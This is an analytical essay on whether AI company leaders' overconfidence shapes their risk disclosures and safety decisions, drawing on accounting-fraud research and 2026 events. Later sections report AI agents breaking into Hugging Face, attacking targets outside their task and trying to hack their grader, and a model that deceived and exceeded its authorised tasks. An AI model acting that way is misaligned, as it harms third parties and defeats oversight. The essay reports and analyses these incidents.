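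Suppose a company has sales of 100, growing by 5% a year. Its chief executive is convinced they are growing by 10% and counts doubtful orders as sales to match that rate.

| Year | True sales | Reported sales | Gap | True growth needed to meet next year's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 110 | 5 | 15.2% |
| 2 | 110.25 | 121 | 10.75 | 20.7% |
| 3 | 115.8 | 133.1 | 17.3 | 26.5% |

A good salesperson might close the gap in the first year. After three years, the company would have to grow 26.5% in a single year for its next report to be both true and on trend. If the chief executive instead confessed in the fourth year, true sales would be 121.6, and the company would have to report a fall of 8.7% even though its sales had grown every year.

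Companies in the 36 cases often booked sales too early, which makes the problem worse. A company that borrows 5 from next year's sales starts that year 5 short. To report the figures in the table, it would have to borrow 15.75 in the second year and about 33 in the third.

The real misstatements grew more slowly than this. The median amount rose by 18% from the first year to the second and by 26% from the second to the third, although few cases lasted that long. In the 13 frauds, however, executives kept falsifying the accounts even after business improved, so they were probably not just covering up an old mistake.

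### Bad luck, weak boards or overconfidence

To check whether the 36 companies had simply been unlucky, Schrand and Zechman matched each of them with a company of similar size in the same industry that the SEC had not sanctioned. In the first year of misreporting, true profits fell by a median of 38% at the misreporting companies and 31% at the others. Both groups had a bad year, but only the misreporting companies overstated their profits. Boards and large shareholders looked much the same in both groups, so weak oversight does not obviously explain the difference either, though the sample is small and the measures of oversight are crude.

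Schrand and Zechman describe their direct evidence of overconfidence as mixed. The misreporting companies were hiring while their performance declined, which suggests that managers expected a recovery. Their executives also received less performance-based pay. Some theories predict this for mildly overconfident people but predict more performance-based pay for extremely overconfident people, so almost any difference in pay could count as support. Education and gender, which psychologists link to overconfidence, generally did not differ.

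Two larger samples gave clearer results. In one, which covered 92 software and hardware companies, those whose executives scored higher on overconfidence were more likely to face SEC action over their accounts. Only eight of the 92 had faced any, so reclassifying two or three companies could change the result considerably. The other sample covered all industries from 1989 to 2001 and measured overconfidence partly by whether executives exercised their options late.

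False accounts complicate the option measure because they raise the share price, and therefore the value of unexercised options, which could make an executive look overconfident. But an executive who knows the accounts are false has a strong reason to exercise the options and sell the shares, so one who keeps holding probably does believe in the company.

Suman Banerjee, who led the study of accidents, and three colleagues reported in *Executive Overconfidence and Securities Class Actions* (2018) that companies with overconfident executives were also more likely to face shareholder lawsuits. But shareholders sue when the share price falls, and companies whose leaders take bigger risks will have bigger falls even if those leaders never mislead anyone. The suits are also rare. In Hutton and colleagues' data, 4% of companies faced a securities suit in a given year, so even a 50% increase would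 mean only two more per 100 companies a year.

### Narcissism and fraud

Narcissism may explain the 13 frauds better than overconfidence does. The executives involved had higher fixed and variable pay than those in the other 36 cases, which Schrand and Zechman interpret as a sign of narcissism. At least one executive went to jail in more than 45% of the frauds, compared with 14% of the other cases, and the average sentences were 77 and 48 months, respectively.

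The pay evidence is partly circular, because Schrand and Zechman used personal gain to decide which cases were frauds. Hill and colleagues also found that high pay did not correlate with other signs of self-importance. In 2013, Antoinette Rijsenbilt and Harry Commandeur used a broader index of narcissism and also reported more fraud under narcissistic chief executives of S&P 500 companies. Their evidence of fraud came from SEC enforcement, so it shares a weakness with Schrand and Zechman's main sample.

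This evidence is limited because researchers see only the companies that got caught. Suppose 1,000 executives exaggerate slightly in a poor year. Business recovers at 900 of their companies, and nobody investigates. At the other 100, the exaggerations grow, and the SEC catches 36. A researcher who studies those 36 will find that every small exaggeration led to a large one, when the true rate is one in ten.

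Adding companies that the SEC took no action against helps only partly, because some of them may have misreported without being caught. If overconfident executives are careless about hiding their misreporting, the SEC will catch more of them, and they will appear to misreport more often than they do. Schrand and Zechman's account therefore convincingly describes how some scandals develop, but we can't use it to estimate how likely an optimistic leader is to cause one.

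### What the theory predicts for AI

If the same process operates at AI companies, an overconfident leader's company will sincerely understate a danger and then find the mistake hard to correct. Its private risk estimates should match its public ones, because the leader believes both. If the company were deceiving the public, its private estimates would be higher than its public ones.

AI companies should find it easier to correct an estimate of risk than companies do to correct an overstated sales figure. A sale booked early is missing from next year's accounts, but a company can say that its new model is more dangerous than the last without admitting that it misjudged the last one.

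Risk estimates can still be costly if the company has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Crossing a threshold in the policy may oblige the company to do something expensive, much as missing a profit forecast costs an executive a bonus. An optimistic leader has the most reason to round an estimate down when it is close to the threshold.

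### Anthropic's estimate of its own speed

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI is speeding up its research. If AI does much of the work of building its successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic considers the threshold met when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the reason.

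The dispute over this estimate began in the spring, before Anthropic adopted that definition. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a February report in which Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before AI could do research entirely by itself.

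Schrand and Zechman's theory would predict small, reassuring errors like the miscounted answer, but a single case could easily be a slip. METR had a better opinion of another Anthropic report from the same period, on the risk that the company's models might sabotage work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) described the evidence as "generally clearly represented".

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. In the public version, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's private central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".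 METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

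This case doesn't fit sincere overconfidence very well, because Anthropic knew about an uncertainty that it left out of its public wording. The wording matched the company's best guess, so it was not a lie, but a reader who saw "not yet" could not have known that the estimate was within a few hundredths of the threshold.

Dario Amodei's temperament is also probably not the main reason for his company's low estimate. Brinsa reports that in September he named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern, and called on the industry to slow down. Experts with no commercial interest in the answer had guessed even lower than the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only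 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Bad news that Anthropic volunteered

Other parts of the August report count against the idea that Anthropic avoids bad news. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for some users. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off in conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026.

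ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and that it revised its earlier assessment of the risk once it had. For eleven months, then, the company sincerely believed that a safeguard was working when part of it was not. This is close to the first half of the prediction for AI. The second half failed, because Anthropic corrected the record itself once it knew.

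Commentators disagree about how much credit this deserves. The Next Web calls the filter gap the most serious matter in the report and notes that most coverage led with something else. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. He adds that the company must not be leaving out the worst of it, a condition that applies to all voluntary disclosure.

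### The share-sale filing

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires filing a registration statement, called an S-1, with the SEC. Investors can sue over a false or misleading S-1, so a company's lawyers have reason to insist on warnings that its executives might prefer to soften.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that in the first public version the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. In an amended version on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. METR published its findings three days later. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

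On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing again and stated that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

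Anthropic therefore went from "not yet" to "met" in 88 days. In Schrand and Zechman's cases, misstatements often lasted for years and ended only when the SEC stepped in. It is hard to tell why Anthropic changed faster, because METR's findings, the lawyers' caution and new evidence from inside the company would all have pushed it in the same direction.

The commercial incentive is also unusually hard to interpret. Faster research is a danger, but investors might also pay for it. An executive might exaggerate the speed-up to impress investors, or minimise it to avoid new obligations.

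### What METR could not publish

METR's estimate is itself uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. On a combined index of test results, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

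Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's overall judgment. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

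If rapid AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would be too. But redacting them also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell whether safety or competition motivated any particular redaction. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows that heavy redaction is not inevitable. The evaluators wrote that the companies had withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

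Redaction is also deliberate, and a leader's optimism doesn't explain it. A pessimist who feared that rivals would copy the research might redact even more.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was the incident Altman said he had "felt very viscerally". In August, METR published an independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

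OpenAI can point out that it reported the break-in, stopped the training and let outsiders examine what had happened. A critic could reply that the break-in had already harmed another company, and that risk disclosure is meant to warn people beforehand. The victim could also have gone public, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Anthropic had far more freedom in how it described its research speed, so its wording is better evidence of how a company handles uncomfortable information when no outsider can contradict it.

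To test whether OpenAI's leaders were overconfident, a researcher would need to know how likely they thought such an escape was before it happened in July. Altman's reaction suggests that it shocked him, but it could also have surprised leaders who had correctly put the chance at 5%.

### Late and missing documents

Some companies published no safety information when readers most needed it. In 2025, Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework. In July it released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised. It published both documents in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, so the failure may have been in publishing results rather than in testing.

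Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, but 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety document, saying the model was not among the most advanced.

Three companies with very different leaders fell short of outsiders' expectations within five months. Competition is a more likely common cause than temperament, since each company was hurrying to match the others' releases. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, so a belief that AI is harmless is unlikely to explain his company's silence. He might still be overconfident about his company's ability to control AI.

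Schrand and Zechman's theory explains little about these companies, because it describes how a false figure grows and they gave no figure. Whether anything requires a company to publish is more relevant to a forecaster. An outside group that rates companies' safety can lower a company's score for a missing document, but it can't supply the missing results.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

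Many companies outside the AI laboratories are also silent about AI risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. The sample contained the 100 largest companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers counted a risk as acknowledged if a company recognised that it existed or was relevant, even if the company described no response.

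Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the share among the 1,000 largest is 62%, plus or minus about eight points. Almost no company mentioned the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had ranked it among the most severe risks.

The companies that build general-purpose AI were also selective, with 85% mentioning discrimination in their documents but only 15% mentioning misalignment. The experts had assigned these developers much of the responsibility for addressing AI risks, yet companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks they were most responsible for. The group is small, so 15% may mean only two or three companies. It also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025.

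Overconfident leaders could explain some of this silence, but probably not most of it. Companies already face laws against discrimination and have lawyers who write about it every year, while few laws require them to discuss misalignment. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after climate disclosure became compulsory for all of them, however optimistic their leaders were.

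### Evaluators inside the companies

Disclosure depends on a leader's optimism partly because the leader's staff choose the evidence and write the conclusions. A board may not correct this, because it usually relies on what management shows it. Schrand and Zechman, in a summary of their research, call it an open question whether better monitoring could restrain overconfident executives. They found no sign that companies were watching such executives more closely.

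Outside evaluators can help if they see the raw evidence, but much depends on the terms of their access. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But evaluators who see only a finished report can't find a problem that its writers overlooked, such as a filter that was off without anyone noticing.

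For the assessment of research speed, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic without taking payment. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on unreleased models. This access let them compare Anthropic's public wording with its private estimate, which readers of the August report could not do.

Anthropic made such access more regular in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information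 and ask for delays.

In the sales example, an examiner who arrived in the first year would find a gap of 5, which the company could still admit without much embarrassment. By the third year, the gap would be 17.3 and the executive would have a great deal to lose. Timing matters at least as much in AI. METR's staff started work at Anthropic two days before the August report came out, but the public did not see their findings until 5 November. A company whose research has doubled in speed would make about as much progress during that delay as it used to make in five and a half months.

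These evaluators matter more where shareholders have little power over the leader. Anthropic disclosed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that a firm owned by its co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect most of the board, so the founders do not have complete control. But neither the trust nor an outside investor can easily judge a claim about research speed without help from someone who has seen the data.

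The arrangements still depend on the companies' consent. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its findings. Employees may also hesitate to speak freely after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that was partly about contact with METR. Bank examiners, by contrast, have legal powers, and a bank can't send them away for findings it dislikes.

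## Leaders' beliefs about AI danger and their companies' safety decisions

Leaders have described their views on AI directly in essays, interviews and testimony; their political donations are a poor guide to those views. Three beliefs seem most relevant to safety decisions: how likely a catastrophe is, whether the world is safer if the leader's own company gets ahead, and whether publishing a model protects people or endangers them.

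### How likely a catastrophe is

Amodei gives the highest figure, putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates companies and compiles leaders' public statements. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice".

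Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in 2024 he put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10–20%. In 2026 he told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all".

Altman's tone has changed the most. In 2015 he said AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he urged the US Senate to license AI developers. But in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, and he wrote that the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable" to live through. In a September 2026 interview, he acknowledged that AI could escape human control (Umoh, 2026, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*).

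Hassabis has declined to put a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe but calls it "non-zero". He has said the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. He, Altman and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Zuckerberg is less worried. In a 2024 interview that the Future of Life Institute quotes, he described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta focused more on the risks it could already see. But he thought it made sense to worry about biological weapons.

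Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, holds views even further from Amodei's. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. His optimism also suited Nvidia's business.

### Who should get there first

Amodei argues that by competing, a careful company can get the others to raise their safety standards. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better if Anthropic is ahead, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also thinks that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

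Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he did not trust Google with AI, then founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. According to VandeHei, Hassabis expected scientists and world leaders to govern a single laboratory that would show its work to the public only after solving the big problems. Altman said in India in 2026 that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms", which implies building superintelligence before settling how to govern it.

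Zuckerberg mainly fears that an untrustworthy government or company will have much stronger AI than anyone else. He therefore thinks many people should have strong AI, and he argued in a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that publishing models makes them safer because more people can inspect them. Huang has made a similar argument, as has the French company Mistral, which publishes its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves).

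The argument against publishing weights is that a company can't recall them, and that other people can remove the safeguards. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. The other companies take a middle position. Google publishes smaller models but not Gemini, OpenAI released two open models in 2025 after delaying them for safety tests, and xAI has published older versions of Grok. Zuckerberg moved towards this position in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish.

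### A journalist's reading of their temperaments

Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) profiles Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. VandeHei, who calls the book a "Rosetta Stone" for understanding the three men, labels Amodei the survivalist, Altman the seller and Hassabis the scientist. Amodei compares himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped persuade the United States to build the bomb before Germany could, and then fought to restrain its use. Altman is very persuasive and believes that bigger models will keep getting better. VandeHei advises reading him as wanting to be "the biggest, fastest, at almost any cost".

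These portraits are one journalist's interpretations, condensed by another journalist, not measurements of personality. Much of the unflattering material about Altman comes from former colleagues, some of whom now compete with him. The portraits can also be used to predict opposite decisions. A man who puts speed above almost everything else would be expected to release a model of doubtful safety, but VandeHei also describes Altman as good at working out what people want and appearing to give it to them, which suggests he would hold the model back if the public wanted caution.

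### What the ratings show

If beliefs about catastrophe shaped safety practice, the companies with the most worried leaders should have the best safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table compares both sets of results with the leaders' views.

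| Company | Leader's view of catastrophe | Index grade (score) | Index grade for current harms | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: about 25% | C+ (2.66) | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | Altman: possible, no figure | C (2.28) | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: "non-zero" | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: mostly theoretical | D+ (1.32) | D− | 21% |
| xAI | Musk: 10–20% | F (0.65) | F | 16% |

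The index fits the hypothesis fairly well except for xAI. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other leader, but his company has the lowest grade of the five. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous capabilities and no procedure linking a failed test to a decision about release. Mistral's chief executive, by contrast, calls warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics", and his company ranked last of all nine.

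Ratings also changed while the chief executives stayed the same. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's communications emphasised catastrophic risk more after the company reorganised its AI leadership in 2025 and hired Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Before joining, Wang had warned in a co-written paper that rogue actors could use superhuman AI to engineer biological weapons. Zuckerberg's hiring may therefore have affected Meta's safety practices more than his own beliefs did.

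### Do the ratings reward talk?

The comparison is partly circular because the index gives companies some credit when their leaders talk about danger. One indicator is whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk. Two others are whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised, and whether it answered the institute's survey.

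The direct effect is probably small. All three indicators are among the ten in the "information sharing" area, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, the three would count for 3/10 × 1/6, or 5% of the total. Going from the bottom grade (0) to the top (4.3) on all three would then raise a company's overall score by about 0.2 points, compared with Anthropic's 1.34-point lead over Meta.

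The five companies also stay in the same order when the whole information-sharing area is left out. Their letter grades in the other five areas average 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI.

An indirect effect is harder to rule out, because reviewers could choose how to weight the indicators and may have graded a company with a worried leader more generously on other indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers have serious concerns about advanced AI themselves. Musk's xAI is again the best counterexample. It failed even though Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

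This problem affects the grades for current harms least, since they depend mostly on how models perform in safety tests and on documented incidents. Alibaba Cloud, whose leaders rarely mention extreme risks in public, got a C− for current harms. Meta and xAI got lower grades, xAI despite Musk's warnings about catastrophe. Leaders therefore don't seem to have to talk about catastrophe for their company to get a middling grade.

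Stelling and colleagues gave each framework a separate score for "tone from the top", based on its commitments to managing risk. Anthropic and xAI both scored 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. But for actual measures to reduce risk, xAI scored 5%, the lowest of all twelve companies, compared with 20% for Meta and 27% for Google DeepMind. The tone score is based on sentences such as xAI's assurance that it "seriously considers safety and security", which a policy team could have written without consulting Musk.

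The two ratings are not independent, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work. Both ratings also rely largely on what companies publish, which may not match what they do.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the original version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, regardless of what competitors did. By 2025, the promise already had an exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger.

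In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it was not committing to follow them alone. The change came within weeks of an essay containing Amodei's sharpest public warning so far, that humanity was about to gain "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's commitments had begun to weaken as Amodei's conviction about the danger grew.

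A forecaster who knew only that Amodei thought catastrophe unusually likely would have predicted this decision incorrectly, but might have predicted it correctly by also considering his views about being first. The following invented numbers show how.

| Chance of catastrophe if... | A very worried leader | A less worried leader |
|---|---|---|
| every company races | 25% | 3% |
| only the leader's company pauses | 27% | 2% |
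| every company slows down | 15% | 1% |

A leader's decision to pause alone depends on how much difference he thinks a pause would make. The very worried leader won't pause alone because he thinks more reckless companies would take the lead, but he will campaign for everyone to slow down. The less worried leader has a safety reason to pause alone, even though he thinks catastrophe is about eight times less likely.

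The very worried leader's reasoning depends on his company being more careful than its rivals. That belief is convenient, and probably common because leaders tend to overrate their own companies. Amodei, Altman and Musk can't all be right that the world is safer with their own company in the lead.

Competition explains the decision at least as well. Reviewers for the index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. The leaders of these four companies disagree about how likely catastrophe is, but all four companies backed away from their promises.

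By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. But the proposals would take effect only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and no company offered to stop first.

### 12 September 2026

Pressure to slow AI development had grown by September. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, a former Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, and the midterm elections were less than eight weeks away. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the order of events on Saturday 12 September, in Eastern time.

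In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that calls for a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He says he changed his mind about the speed of development because AI had begun to help build its successors and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer.

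The other was the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

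He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Until that happened, he wrote, democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

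Musk shared the essay with the comment "Dario is right". Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 open letter.

Altman followed at 12:30 p.m., writing that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He also promised to let in outside evaluators and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

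At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", though the details needed work. Berkowitz counts this as a fourth laboratory's agreement. But Hassabis had given up the title of chief executive five weeks earlier, so his support was weaker evidence of what Google would do.

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg pushed back against the idea of a coordinated slowdown.

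Sceptics suspected a commercial motive. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their announcements were an attempt to get regulation written in their favour. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its leader proposed slowing down. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone than a company trying to catch up.

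### What the companies did next

OpenAI was the first to make a commercial sacrifice. On 28 September, 16 days after the endorsements, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay for customers was a matter of weeks.

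Altman's statement two weeks earlier would have been a better guide to this decision than his reputation for speed, which would have been a poor one. The break-in would also have been a better guide, because it had made another failure of the same kind much more damaging to OpenAI.

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks, and OpenAI announced its own arrangements about a month later. Anthropic took longer to slow down than to keep that promise. It introduced its newest model, Mythos 5.2, in November, and Amodei wrote only on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

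On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's promise to pause, which it had dropped in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute.

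Tegmark's signature is consistent with his institute's ratings, because a company can rank first of nine with a C+ and still be unsafe. However, the organisers aren't fully independent of the competing companies, since the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI.

Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in his second essay that month. He wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The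 promise to stop is also difficult to test, because Amodei doesn't have to say in advance what would change his mind.

### Did circumstances decide?

Temperament is stable by definition, so it can't by itself explain why a leader changes position. Amodei dismissed a pause in 2023 and called for a slowdown in 2026. Altman asked for licensing, then opposed government approval, then welcomed federal safety standards. The technology and the political pressure changed between these statements.

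However, a leader can change course when circumstances change and still hold the same beliefs. Amodei says that slowing down was pointless while the models were too weak to learn from, and became worthwhile once they were capable enough. This explanation fits what he did in September, but he gave it afterwards. It would be more convincing if he had written down in 2023 what would make him want to slow down.

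The agreement of four very different men also suggests that circumstances mattered more than character. But it is weaker evidence than four separate decisions would be, because Musk, Altman and Hassabis were all responding to the same essay, and agreeing with it required little of them. Altman's decision was the most independent of the three, because days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had publicly supported international rules on when development should slow or stop.

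Zuckerberg knew about the same break-in and faced the same Congress as the four leaders who endorsed a slowdown, so those circumstances alone don't explain why he refused. He had also expressed the least concern about catastrophe of the five, as expected if beliefs predict decisions. But a holdout chosen at random would have been the least concerned leader one time in five, so this is only modest evidence. Zuckerberg had taken the same position on the AI workers' petition in July. However, Meta's business differs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and it was behind them, which gave him a commercial reason to object both times.

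Leaders' beliefs about AI danger therefore seem to predict what they say about regulation and slowdowns better than they predict how their companies behave. Those beliefs are consistent with Zuckerberg's refusal and Musk's endorsement, but not with the failing grade Musk's company received or Anthropic's retreat in February.

### Who moves first and who follows through

Temperament might still determine who acts first when circumstances push every leader toward the same decision. Amodei published the first detailed plan and made the first unconditional promise, which fits both Roose's description of him as preoccupied with catastrophe and Karpf's observation that Anthropic was ahead. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a case in which a worried leader proposed a slowdown while their company was behind, or a relaxed leader proposed one while their company was ahead.

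Amodei's follow-through looks more reliable than Altman's when judged by access for evaluators, but less reliable when judged by what each leader gave up in the first month. Anthropic was the first to let evaluators in. OpenAI was the first to hold back a model, and it also postponed its share sale while Anthropic went on preparing its own. OpenAI also had more to repair, since the July break-in was its own.

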